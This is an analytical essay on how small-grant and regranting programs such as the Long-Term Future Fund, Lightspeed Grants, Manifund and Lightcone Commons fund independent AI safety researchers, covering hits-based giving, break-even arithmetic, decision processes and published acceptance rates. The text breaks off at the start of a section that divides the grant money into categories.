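# Small grants and regranting for independent AI safety researchers: how the programs work and what became of the grants

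## The argument for funding people before they have results

Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will fail because a few large successes are expected to make up for the failures. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, adopted the phrase in a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky, which begins with expected value. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. A funder who cares only about the expected total should therefore be willing to back work that is more than 90% likely to fail, if success would do enough good.

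That calculation doesn't favor the risky grant over the safe one. The case for paying an unproven researcher's rent for six months depends on several further claims about how research careers and funders work, and some are better supported than others.

### The premises

The argument depends mostly on the claim that outcomes are highly skewed. Karnofsky supported it with three historical examples: the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research and the Green Revolution, Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill, and the donors behind the conservative legal movement in the United States. A portfolio with one of these successes and many failures would still have done very well. In a footnote, he conceded that survivorship bias might be at work, but replied that the examples came from a short list of prominent philanthropists, not a huge pool. That is a fair reply, but none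 of the three was a small grant to a beginner. The examples show that philanthropy as a whole has produced large successes, which leaves open whether grants of $50,000 do.

If the skew is real, it changes what a grantmaker should spend time on. Zach Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, works through a case. Moving $1 million from an ordinary project to one that is ten times as good per dollar gains $9 million of value. Rescuing a project that is one and a half times as good as the ordinary one, or stopping one that is half as good, gains $500,000. Finding one outstanding project is worth eighteen correct calls near the borderline. (He adds that many of his observations are a priori and do not come from experience.)

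The argument also claims that nobody can reliably pick the winners in advance, especially in a young field. Open Philanthropy called hits rare and "probably hard to predict", and warned that funding only what experts endorse or strong evidence supports would exclude the best opportunities along with the bad ones. Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, offers his own prediction-market company, Manifold, as an example. The startup accelerator Y Combinator and another funder rejected it before a small-grant program funded it, though one success story is weak evidence. The argument also requires grantmakers to choose better than chance but far from perfectly. If they couldn't tell applicants apart at all, a program could simply award grants by lottery, while a 90% failure rate would be a sign of incompetence in grantmakers who could reliably identify the winners.

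The argument also depends on small grants changing what people do. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until its managers decided in 2026 to close it. It estimated that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of work, at stipends of about $100,000 a year, so a $50,000 grant supports one person for six months. Some applicants would otherwise take an unrelated job, and a grant may determine whether they enter the field. Others have savings or another offer in AI safety, and a grant may change very little for them.

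Another argument is speed. Manifund's regranting program gives people working in AI safety, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 or more and lets each of them make grants alone, typically of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund says that money can reach a grantee's bank account less than a week after the regrantor recommends the grant, which matters for travel, computing time or a hire who won't wait. LTFF made a similar argument about new research areas, which it said other funders could take six to 24 months to start paying for. Stein-Perlman values quick commitments but also thinks that a donor who knows little now and will know more later usually does better to wait.

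The last claim is that people close to the work know things that foundations do not. A regrantor hears about a promising student before the student has written anything a program officer could read. Manifund likens the job to angel investing and to hiring, advises funding people rather than projects, and treats budgets as votes that go to experts with good records. According to LTFF's closing announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, part of its thesis was to rely on people who spend most of their time doing the kind of work they want grantees to do. The drawback is that people close to the work are also close to the applicants. Karnofsky acknowledged this in 2016. He lived with friends who shared his interests, and he judged that asking such friends to stand aside would lose more in missed opportunities than it would gain in objectivity. His reasoning holds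 only if the friends' advice leads to highly successful grants.

These premises support funding unproven people in general, but not specifically through a separate small fund. Late in 2024, LTFF argued that such a fund could fill gaps left by other funders. Most major funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Others wanted a track record, took applications only in certain windows, or avoided projects that might embarrass them. Some had financial or social ties to the AI companies whose work an independent researcher might want to criticize. LTFF put the smallest sensible budget at well over $1 million a year. One million, split between training and research, would support about five to ten people learning or changing careers and two to five full-time independent researchers.

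The gap has since narrowed. According to the closing announcement, few others made grants in AI safety when LTFF began in 2017, but several funders now run high-volume programs covering technical research, career transitions and policy. The same $50,000 grant may therefore have made more of a difference in 2018 than it would in 2026, and a success rate from the early years is a poor guide to the value of a grant today.

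The foundation that popularized the argument has also become more cautious. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the 2016 post under the foundation's new name, still defends risky grants. But it says that staff estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and that this is a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases. The foundation also wants clear goals and looks for people with strong track records, because past performance has been one of the better predictors it has found. David Baker, its main example of a hit, was already a leader in protein design when he received the money. An exploratory grant, by definition, goes to a person or an idea without such a record. The two arguments overlap, but a reader can accept the case for hits-based giving and still doubt the case for funding beginners.

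### What one success has to be worth

If a program makes 20 grants of $50,000 and 5% succeed, the one success has to be worth $1 million for the program to break even. In LTFF's terms, that half-year grant must lead to as much value as ten person-years of the work that the $1 million could have bought elsewhere. This is demanding but not absurd. Someone who enters the field because of the grant and does solid work for a decade would come near it, provided that nobody else would have brought them in and that their later employers could not have hired someone equally good.

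In general, if each grant costs *c*, a share *p* of grants succeed, and a share *k* of those successes would not have happened without the grant, each success must be worth *c* / (*p* × *k*). For grants of $50,000:

| True success rate | Value needed per success | Value needed if half the successes would have happened anyway | Chance of no success among 23 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.5 million | $5 million | 63% |
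| 5% | $1 million | $2 million | 31% |
| 10% | $500,000 | $1 million | 9% |
| 20% | $250,000 | $500,000 | under 1% |

The middle columns show that a manager who selects slightly better, raising the success rate from 2% to 5%, cuts the required value of a success by more than half. They also show that this value depends heavily on *k*, which can't be determined from a list of successful grantees because it depends on what they would have done without the grant.

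A donor deciding whether to give more should use a lower success rate than the program's average, because the extra money pays for grants the program would otherwise have turned down. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, a 2023 post by LTFF, warns that donors often assume their money pays for a charity's average or even its best work. A program might easily meet a donor's standard with its first million and still fall short with its third.

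The right-hand column shows why the argument is hard to check against experience. If the true success rate is 5%, a review of 23 grants will find no successes 31% of the time (0.95^23). If the rate is 10%, it will still find none about 9% of the time. Finding exactly one success hardly helps distinguish the two rates, because that result is only about 1.6 times as likely at 5% as at 10%. At a 5% rate, a reviewer would need to look at 59 grants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

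Skewed returns make evaluation even harder, because counting successes ignores their size. Suppose one grant in a hundred produces $10 million of value and the rest produce nothing. Each $50,000 grant is then worth $100,000 on average, so the program produces twice what it spends. Yet an honest evaluator who sampled 23 grants would find no successes 79% of the time and would report a total failure. An evaluator whose sample happened to include one success would estimate an average of about $435,000 a grant, more than four times the true average.

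### Objections and replies

If failures are expected and small samples can excuse any number of them, no record could ever count against a grantmaker. A funder can answer this objection by stating in advance the success rate it expects and the value of a success, rather than only that hits are rare, because specific numbers can turn out to be wrong. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (Wildeford 2016), published within a year of Karnofsky's post, found the approach plausible and proposed a study to count the hits. Coefficient Giving says that its grant investigators forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts, and it names bets that have not succeeded so far, including gene drives against malaria and advocacy for pandemic preparedness. Small programs also hold poor results against grantees. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch 2023),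 by one of LTFF's managers, lists reasons for rejecting applicants, and perhaps the most common was that LTFF had funded the applicant before and found the results mediocre. But refusing someone a second grant is a judgment on one person and gives little evidence of whether the program as a whole breaks even.

A harder objection is that some grants do harm. An investor who backs a bad startup loses only the stake, but an AI safety grant can speed up the development of more capable AI systems (one regrant, described in the funders' case histories below, may have done so), put a poor advocate in front of officials, or pay someone careless with dangerous information. Linch describes an application, full of buzzwords and with a few endorsements, that LTFF's managers read closely and still could not distinguish from ordinary capabilities research.

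Chen and the blogger Jeff Kaufman argued about this in the comments. Chen compared the work to seed investing, where missing the one enormous success matters far more than funding 99 duds. Kaufman objected that a grantmaker, unlike a seed investor, has no limit on its losses. Chen accepted the point but doubted that it should count for much, and gave two sets of 100 projects to show when it would matter. In the first, one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest are worth roughly zero, so funding everything yields +600. In the second, two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, so funding everything yields −1,000. His intuition was that the real world looks like the first.

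Even there, the case against screening is weaker than he made it sound. A check that caught all four harmful projects would raise the total above 600 if its chance of rejecting the one success was below 40%. Neither man had data on how often a screen would make that mistake. The break-even calculation can also include harm. If 5% of grants succeed, half of those successes would have come anyway, and 2% of grants do $1 million of damage each, the required value per success rises from $2 million to $2.8 million, which is tolerable. Ten times the damage would raise it to $10 million, and the estimate of harm would then matter more than anything else in the calculation.

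Harm is more likely when many people can each fund a project alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who all want the common good and can each launch an initiative that affects everyone. If each acts on personal judgment, the group launches such initiatives more often than is best, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner tends to overpay because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

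Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that a project is mildly harmful, and that funders' estimates of its value scatter around the truth with a standard deviation equal to the harm. One funder has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good project. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. If the project is instead beneficial by the same margin, and any member of a five-person committee can veto it, the committee rejects it 58% of the time, while a single funder would reject it 16% of the time. Manifund has this second error in mind when it praises regrantors for deciding alone, as did Open Philanthropy when it advised keeping the number of decision-makers small. Which error is worse depends on how bad the bad projects are. Solo decisions look right where the worst outcome is wasted money, but not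 for work that could cause wider damage.

Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a principle of conformity, which would discourage acting alone. In reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes their concession that history does not clearly support the principle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that the curse does not afflict every agent who acts alone, because an agent aware of being fallible will hold back. An experienced bidder who knows about the winner's curse bids lower, and a regrantor who is the only person keen on a project can likewise ask why others are not. This is a good reply for regrantors who do ask. Chen said in 2023 that Manifund had made about 20 grants and had checked with LTFF or Lightspeed Grants, another small-grant program, on two of them. He thought such checks were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000 but too slow for smaller ones.

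Asking around also bears on the last objection, that a small fund may see mostly applicants whom others have declined. Linch reports that several donors had funded projects because they were confident that LTFF would do so and they could move faster than LTFF, but in several cases LTFF had already declined. Karnofsky also warns in his original post that a funder drawn to superficially exciting projects that nobody else supports will tend to collect those that others rejected for good reasons.

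How much this matters depends on how well the other funders choose. If 10% of applicants would succeed, and another funder accepts 60% of those and 30% of the rest, then 6% of the people it rejects would succeed. If a second, equally skilled funder independently rejects them too, the figure falls to 3.5%, and the break-even value of a success rises from $500,000 for the original pool to about $1.4 million. But a rejection may mean only that the other funder had run out of money, lacked anyone who understood the topic, or did not fund that sort of work, in which case it is not evidence against the project. Linch also describes worrying about warning signs in one applicant's history, then learning that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant and that none of the worries had come true.

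Stein-Perlman's remedy is to ask the funders who turned the applicant down. This works imperfectly because much of what they know is confidential. It also creates a problem that regranting was supposed to avoid. If every regrantor defers to the same few funders, they all repeat those funders' mistakes, and an applicant whom those funders misjudge has no one else to ask for money.

### What would count against the argument

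If outcomes are as skewed as the hits-based argument requires, a few grants should account for most of a program's value. If many grantees did modestly useful work and none did anything remarkable, the grants might still have been worth making, for instance as training, but the hits-based argument would not justify them.

Grantmakers' ratings at the time of the decision should predict results somewhat better than chance. If they do not, the programs could choose grantees by lottery. If the successes come almost entirely from grantees who already had a record, the exploratory grants are not justifying their cost, and Coefficient Giving's preference for proven people looks wiser than the small funds' willingness to fund strangers.

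The premise that small sums change lives can be tested more directly by comparing applicants who just missed a grant with those who just got one. If the premise is right, those who missed out should be doing less in the field some years later. If the two groups look alike, the money mostly went to people who would have managed without it, and *k* in the break-even formula is close to zero. Regrants approved by one person should also have more extreme results, both good and bad, than grants approved by a group. More failures without more big successes would be evidence against letting one person decide.

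Testing any of this takes far more than 23 grants, and LTFF alone has made over 820 since 2017. According to EA Funds, which housed LTFF, they total just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. If 5% of them succeeded, the roughly 41 successes would have to be worth about $850,000 each on average to match the total spent. Someone who traced the outcomes of 200 randomly chosen grants could tell a 5% success rate from a 10% rate about nine times in ten.

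## How each program decides what to fund

An applicant with a master's degree in machine learning and one finished project under a mentor might ask for $40,000 to spend six months on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained AI model. These programs receive many such requests. Whether this one succeeds depends partly on its merits and partly on how many people have to support it, which varies a good deal between programs.

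### LTFF: one manager reads, the average decides

LTFF first rejected clearly unsuitable applications, a step grantmakers call desk rejection. About a quarter of applications ended there, judging by acceptance rates that Bergal, Zhang and colleagues give in the payout report, or public list of grants, for January 2022 to April 2023. Each remaining application went to a fund manager who acted as its principal investigator. The manager read it in detail and could interview the applicant, read earlier work, contact references or consult an outside expert. The manager then wrote a short assessment and gave the application a score between −5 and +5. Other managers could add scores, and LTFF made the grant if the average passed a threshold.

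The threshold depended on how much money the fund had. According to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, it was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 in August 2023, when donations were short. If the lead manager gave the interpretability applicant a 3 and two colleagues gave a 3 and a 2, the average of 2.67 would have been enough for a grant in the spring of 2023 but not in August. If neither colleague had scored the application, the lead manager's 3 would have been enough in August too.

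So it matters how many managers usually scored an application. The managers gave two different answers in a public question session, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang 2023). (Zhang is the manager who wrote about adverse selection as Linch.) One answer was two or three, with more for large or borderline grants. The other was that a single manager judged the vast majority of applications and the chair then checked the result. Both can be true if the chair counts as a second reader.

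The fund was badly overstretched by then. Its outgoing chair, Asya Bergal, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. It received 878 applications in that later year, while its managers' combined time came to about one and a half full-time jobs. That left roughly three hours per application, even if they did nothing else.

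One manager guessed in 2023 that the fund did explicit back-of-the-envelope calculations on 5–20% of grants. Another had estimated rough values for whole classes of grants, such as independent research, and then applied rules of thumb to individual cases. A third compared each application with a hypothetical grant that was only just worth making. If that grant cost $10,000, for example, the manager would ask whether four like it would do more good than a proposed $40,000 grant.

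Managers took care over the exact score only near the threshold, so the scores say little about how they ranked the stronger applications. A better guide is the set of fictional grants that LTFF built from real applications, to show donors what different amounts of money would buy over six months. These are the ones closest to the imagined case:

| If LTFF raised | It would also fund |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year's stipend ($55,000) for a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science, to look for new ways in which advanced models fail |
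| $1 million | A year's stipend ($120,000) for a researcher with a machine learning PhD, to develop a new approach to interpretability |
| $5 million | Nine months' support ($75,000) for a gifted master's graduate working with a senior researcher on safety evaluations |
| $7.5 million | A year's grant ($85,000) for a computer science PhD graduate whose earlier upskilling grant (money for learning or changing careers) had produced little |
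| $10 million | A six-month stipend ($40,000) for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a well-known institution |

The $40,000 request ranks last, at a bar lower than any LTFF had used, while a request for three times as much ranks near the top. Evidence about the applicant seems to have counted for more than the size of the request. However, the post warns that these sketches leave out much of what managers would know about an applicant's fit for the project.

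It also describes the typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a selective university with an above-average but unexceptional record. Often a prominent researcher is mentoring the applicant and likes the project, but LTFF's managers don't like it. Zhang put the median application of this kind slightly below 2.5. Further signs of dedication or exceptional talent would raise the score, and deceit, reckless solo action or rumors of bad conduct would lower it. Such requests were still borderline in 2024, when LTFF's *The grant decision boundary* included a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research among the fund's narrow decisions. A year earlier, LTFF had published fictional versions of promising applications that it turned down for lack of money.

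A manager who liked the project then had to decide how much to grant. A common rule was to pay about 70% of what the applicant could earn for similar work in industry. By that rule, the request for $40,000 over six months would be right for someone who could earn about $114,000 a year. If the manager thought $90,000 was more realistic, the grant would be $31,500. Managers were more willing to cut requests than to raise them.

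Zhang mentioned a small conflict of interest with an organization that might apply, and expected to stand aside if it did. This is one manager's intention, and it doesn't show how close a friendship had to be before a manager was expected to withdraw.

The median wait for a reply was 29 days during the period the payout report covers. By September 2023, the median was about a month and the average about two months, and rejected applicants rarely learned why they were turned down.

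### Lightspeed and the S-process

Lightspeed Grants ran a $5 million round in 2023, funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, organized the round. Its head, Oliver Habryka, was also an LTFF manager. Lightcone wanted the application to take one to two hours. The interpretability applicant would have explained why the project was a good idea and why they were suited to it, and given a rough budget. About five evaluators then judged the projects. Lightspeed chose these evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for knowing applicants and referees. It aimed to answer within 60 days, or within 14 for applicants who asked for a faster decision.

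The evaluators did not vote. Lightspeed used a version of the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had developed to distribute Tallinn's money. Each evaluator gets a budget and states how much good an extra dollar would do for each project at each level of funding. Suppose Ana and Ben have $60,000 each and enter these values per dollar:

| Use of the money | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
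| Interpretability applicant, first $20,000 | 5 | 3 |
| Interpretability applicant, next $20,000 | 4 | 1 |
| Summer school, up to $40,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Policy paper, up to $40,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Translation project, up to $40,000 | 1 | 2 |

The software first calculates what each evaluator would fund alone. Ana would give the applicant $40,000 and the summer school $20,000. Ben would give the policy paper $40,000 and the applicant $20,000. Both have paid for the applicant's first $20,000, so each gets $10,000 back. Ana's refund goes to her next choice, more money for the summer school, and Ben's goes to the translation project. If these refunds had created a new overlap, the software would have repeated the step until no overlap remained. The applicant ends up with $40,000, with $30,000 from Ana and $10,000 from Ben.

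Refunds remove one reason for donors to wait. Without them, Ana and Ben might each hold back in the hope that the other would pay. Lightspeed's organizers said this was common among donors.

Ben's lukewarm opinion doesn't hurt the applicant here. If he had valued the project at zero, Ana would have paid the whole $40,000. At LTFF, a 4 from Ana and a 1 from Ben would average 2.5 and miss the 2.9 threshold. The S-process is therefore more likely to fund projects that divide opinion, but it is also more exposed to the unilateralist's curse, because one optimistic evaluator with enough money can get a bad project funded.

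An evaluator could try to cheat by understating the value of a project that others were sure to fund. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that some gaming is possible but thinks it would be obvious to the other participants. He has taken part in SFF's process four times, so he knows it well but is not neutral.

For urgent requests, Lightspeed let people in SFF's speculation grant program use their budgets on its applicants. Suppose the interpretability applicant's savings will run out in three weeks, and a grantor with a $100,000 budget sends $10,000 at once. The main round later awards the project $40,000. Under the simplest version of the rule, $10,000 of that refills the grantor's budget and the applicant receives the other $30,000. If the round awards nothing, the applicant keeps the $10,000 and the grantor has $90,000 left. (Lightspeed adjusted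 the budgets less mechanically, according to how much value it thought each fast grant had produced.)

If later rounds refill 80% of what the grantor spends, $100,000 can pay for up to $500,000 of grants over time. If they refill half, it can pay for $200,000. Refills reward grantors for predicting what the next evaluators will like, which is not quite the same as predicting which work will last. The evaluators may judge a project before the applicant finishes it.

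SFF also uses speculation grants as a filter. An application without one normally doesn't get full consideration in the main round, although evaluators can now make exceptions.

### Manifund: one person is enough

At Manifund, the applicant has to persuade one regrantor, who publishes the reasons for the grant and can get the money to the applicant within a week. A request for $40,000 is small enough that the regrantor does not have to check with other funders first.

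This is probably the easiest route for someone whose mentor knows a regrantor. Ben's low opinion can't pull down an average, and Ana doesn't have to wait for a round to close. But the speed doesn't help applicants if no regrantor is interested in their work. Publishing the reasons for a grant lets other people criticize the choice, which may improve later grants. When the payment is made within days, though, there is little time for criticism to change the current one.

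### What Lightcone Commons changes

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in 2026, offers the S-process to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, including about $2 million from LTFF. Applications closed on August 23. Recommendations were due around October 23, and further rounds were planned every three months.

The application has four required parts: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistics. Staff read each application when it arrives and add star ratings, subject tags and a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. Evaluators then rank the projects by priority. Donors can also rank projects themselves, or they can rank the evaluators and fund one evaluator's choices until the next one looks no better than another evaluator's.

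When several people want to fund the same project, they split the amount they both want to give in proportion to their budgets. Lightspeed had split it equally. Suppose Ana directs $3 million and wants to give an applicant $40,000, while Ben directs $1 million and wants to give $20,000. Ana pays $15,000 of the first $20,000 and Ben pays $5,000. Ana then pays the next $20,000 alone, for a total of $35,000. If either of them changes a budget or a ranking, the software recalculates the split.

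Donors can also give budgets to direct grantors, who make grants alone and get their money back in the way described above for speculation grants. The platform encourages donors to repay part of the cost even when a project narrowly misses out in the main round, and to give more to grantors whose choices look especially good in hindsight. Direct grants will be scarce in the first round, but Habryka wants most successful applicants in later rounds to have at least some money within one to two weeks.

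Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct and the platform charges 3%, both on top of the grant. A $40,000 grant costs donors $42,000, of which $800 goes to evaluators. A $1 million grant would earn them $20,000, but probably wouldn't take 25 times as long to assess. An evaluator who cared mainly about pay would therefore favor large grants to organizations, even though Habryka says many of the most effective grants are small. Donors' main protection is that they can read the evaluators' reasoning and stop following anyone whose choices they dislike.

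Evaluators no longer have to look at every application. In SFF's 2026 round, according to Zvi, each evaluator had a nominal 30 hours to review over 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. He routinely spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still thought the process was breaking down. On Lightcone Commons, where he is a paid evaluator, he plans to skip most projects outside his main interests. The interpretability applicant should therefore get a closer reading, because the subject is popular with these evaluators. If an applicant's topic is less familiar, the screening staff may be the only people who read the application.

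### What they say they look for

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), LTFF's sister fund, uses the same −5 to +5 scale, with a threshold of 2.5 to 3. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* sets out its criteria, which usefully supplement what LTFF's managers wrote about their own decisions.

| Criterion | LTFF and ARM Fund | Lightspeed | Manifund | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | A strong one helps, but ARM Fund accepts other signs of promise from newcomers | Applicants explain why they suit the project | Regrantors should back people more than projects | Applicants say who is involved |
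| References | LTFF's lead manager may contact them | Evaluators' networks include applicants and referees | The regrantor's own knowledge can replace them | Up to each evaluator |
| Quality of reasoning | LTFF's managers ask whether the specific proposal is compelling | Applicants explain plainly why the project is a good idea | Up to the regrantor | Up to each evaluator |
| Path to impact | ARM Fund prefers a clear one but will accept a vaguer one | A chance of substantially improving humanity's future | Up to the regrantor | Applicants say what they would do with the money |
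| Risk of harm | LTFF rejects projects it expects to do net harm; ARM Fund looks for work that speeds up AI or makes dangerous AI look safe | Up to each evaluator | Up to the regrantor | Basic fraud checks; no donor can veto another's grant |

ARM Fund also considers what a grant might teach other funders. For example, it justifies LTFF's early support for Robert Miles's AI safety explainer videos partly as a way to learn whether public videos could work.

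The interpretability applicant still can't tell from this how a manager would weigh a thin track record against a good mentor. LTFF combined everything into one number, and Lightcone Commons lets evaluators use any method they like. Many public funders are more explicit. In American grant competitions for homelessness services, a written scoring sheet may offer up to eight points for supplying the promised number of apartments and two for raising clients' incomes. A sheet like that makes it easier to notice when a reviewer is backing a favorite. It would be harder to write one for exploratory research, where nobody knows in advance what a good result will look like, and LTFF deliberately chose managers who disagreed about what was worth funding. LTFF could still have asked each manager to score the track record, the proposal and the risk of harm separately, then checked later which scores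 predicted how the grants turned out.

### How light is the scrutiny?

The application paperwork can fairly be called "low scrutiny." An application for $40,000 takes two hours, and the programs don't require a detailed theory of how the research will reduce risk.

They also seem to ask little of grantees afterwards. ARM Fund describes a legal check after approval, which almost every application passes, and then the paperwork needed to receive the money. Some LTFF grants were meant to produce something specific, such as a $71,000 grant to study the regulation of prediction markets, which was to end in a written report to EA Funds. But one LTFF manager favored paying less than industry salaries partly to deter people who expected little supervision and thought they could get by without much visible progress. That concern would make little sense if grantees had to account closely for their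 time. Grantees who took a job halfway through could return money, and some did.

The stronger check comes when a grantee applies again. When this happened at LTFF, the managers had the earlier results to consider. This puts some pressure on people who want a second grant, but none on someone who takes six months of funding, leaves the field, and may never tell the fund what happened.

The programs can examine applicants much more closely than their plans. Lightspeed chose evaluators partly for the people they knew, and LTFF's managers considered references and even rumors. One manager recommended $100,000 for highly mathematical research that he had not studied closely, relying mainly on good references and the understanding the researcher had shown in other discussions. An applicant with years of public writing and several well-placed acquaintances may have received far more scrutiny than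 any application form could provide, most of it before applying.

This kind of knowledge is easier to get about some applicants than others, though. An LTFF manager had about three hours per application and could learn a good deal about a colleague's friend by asking one question, but would have had to start from nothing with a stranger.

### The insider objection

One objection to programs that rely on personal knowledge is that they will favor people who already belong to the right circles. LTFF's circle was effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. For Zhang's question session, an LTFF manager looked at about 200 applications and estimated that 50–60% of the applicants had heard of the fund through the EA community, another 10–15% through AI safety or EA programs, and fewer than 5% through online searches. Another manager wrote that almost all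 grantees were in practice closely tied to the EA community and others close to it.

These figures could arise without favoritism, because people who already care about AI safety are more likely both to know the community and to have a relevant project. But even if managers treated every application equally, a fund that most outsiders never hear of would still give most of its money to insiders.

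Having several programs helps less than it might seem to, because some of the same people are involved in more than one. Zhang thought that Lightspeed shared a number of applicants and evaluators with LTFF. Habryka managed grants at LTFF, ran Lightspeed and is now a founder and evaluator at Lightcone Commons, where the head of LTFF is also an evaluator. Other evaluators in the first round include the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the chief strategy officer of Epoch AI, which are both research organizations in the same field. Lightcone Commons doesn't restrict which organizations evaluators may recommend, so donors have to watch for conflicts of interest themselves. Conflicts of interest are also a concern in Manifund's regranting, where one regrant went to the regrantor's own organization.

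One argument for relying on personal knowledge of applicants is that it protects donors. Habryka argues that applicants have every reason to oversell themselves, which makes evaluation adversarial, and that someone who has worked with an applicant is harder to fool than someone who has only read the form. This is a good reason to use references, but a weaker reason to rely on the evaluators' own acquaintances, because a former supervisor outside the community could provide the same information.

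The programs also point out that they are open to outsiders. Lightspeed took applications from anyone, and Lightcone Commons does too, although Habryka warns that sending money to India or Russia has been nearly impossible. LTFF's managers said they wanted more applications from outside Western Europe and the English-speaking countries, and that they had made few grants to developing countries because they lacked relevant applications. One manager wanted researchers to be able to enter AI alignment without joining the EA community. These replies address who may apply, but the objection is also about who hears about the programs and who gets the benefit of the doubt.

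Changing the evaluators would help more. SFF rotates its evaluators regularly, and Lightcone Commons lets donors bring their own. Lightcone Commons has also imported recent applications from LTFF and Manifund, so an applicant unknown to one set of evaluators can reach others without writing a new proposal. How much this helps depends on whether new donors bring in evaluators from outside the existing circle or follow the current ones.

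LTFF asked applicants how they had heard of the fund, so it could have compared acceptance rates for strangers and community members with similar records. That comparison would have answered the objection better than a general invitation to apply.

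## What the published grant records show

LTFF's published acceptance rates show how much the fund's standard depended on how much money it had. The rates cover all applicants together, so readers can't tell from them whether strangers had a harder time than insiders. The figures below come from four of the fund's payout reports, which are public lists of the grants it made in each period.

| Period | Grants | Paid out | Average grant | Acceptance, excluding desk rejections | Acceptance, all applications |
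|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 21 | $875,150 | $41,700 | – | – |
| Late 2021 | 34 | $2.08 million | $61,200 | 54% | – |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,200 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | $38,000 | 23.7% | 19.3% |

Three very large grants account for the high average in late 2021. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists them: $305,000 for a summer research fellowship, $250,000 for a professor to hire a programmer, and $250,000 for a four-year undergraduate degree. Without these grants, the average would be about $41,200.

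The median grant was smaller than any of these averages. It was $30,000 in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) and the same five years later among the grants listed in the last report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. Of the 129 grants on that list, 36 were for less than $10,000, and the nine of $100,000 or more accounted for 29% of the money.

These totals are inexact. The late 2021 report's text gives a total $42,000 lower than the one in its heading. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a retreat for contest winners at $72,000 in one place and $54,543 in another. The differences are too small to affect the trends.

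### Why acceptance fell

Applications were rising well before funding ran short. LTFF received an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. It raised its funding threshold in late 2022, around the time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending a large source of donations. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new threshold would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year. That change alone would have cut an acceptance rate of 50% to about 36%.

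Then the fund nearly ran out of money. It spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023, and on July 3 it had $992,870 in reserve. It wanted to raise at least $10 million for the year ahead. In the meantime, it put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of grants that had cleared the higher threshold.

The shortage coincided with a decision to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of LTFF's funding in 2022. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy offered to match small donors' gifts two to one for six months, up to $3.5 million, and donors gave enough to claim the full amount. Zhang and colleagues hoped the separation would bring in more varied views and make funders and grantees more independent. But LTFF couldn't replace a donor of that size quickly. It paid out about $490,000 a month from May 2023 to March 2024, down from $760,000 a month over the previous 16 months.

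In a comment on the 2023 report that the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) posted on the EA Forum, an applicant said they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over four months without getting an answer. Someone replied with an apology for the delay and the missed emails.

LTFF's funding threshold peaked around September 2023 and had returned to roughly its early 2023 level by the time of the last report. Interpretability was an exception: LTFF had become stricter about those applications because other funders and employers had moved into the subject, partly in response to results from LTFF's grantees.

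The fund became more selective after the first stage of review. Desk rejections fell from about a quarter of applications to 19%, but a larger share of applicants were rejected after a full reading.

The acceptance rate may also have fallen less than the table suggests. If 327 grants were 37.4% of applications, there were about 870 applications, but LTFF's monthly averages imply nearly 1,200 over the same 16 months. The published rate may leave out applications that were withdrawn or still awaiting a decision. With all applications included, the rate would be about 28%, and the later fall to 19.3% would be a drop of about 30%, not nearly half. This correction is rough, because the later rate may also leave out such applications.

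Because LTFF's threshold changed, its managers could identify the 28% of earlier 2022 grants that would have failed the later standard. Comparing those grantees' later work with that of the others would show whether the managers' scores predicted much near the threshold. LTFF doesn't seem to have published this comparison.

### Research, training and organizations

The last report gives a short purpose for each of its 129 listed grants, usually in the applicant's own words. These descriptions are enough for a rough division of the money:

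- **Upskilling** includes any grant whose description mentions studying, tuition for a degree, building career skills, changing careers or testing one's suitability for research, even if it also promises research.
- **Organizations and programs** includes grants that pay for an organization's or program's own work, or for starting one.
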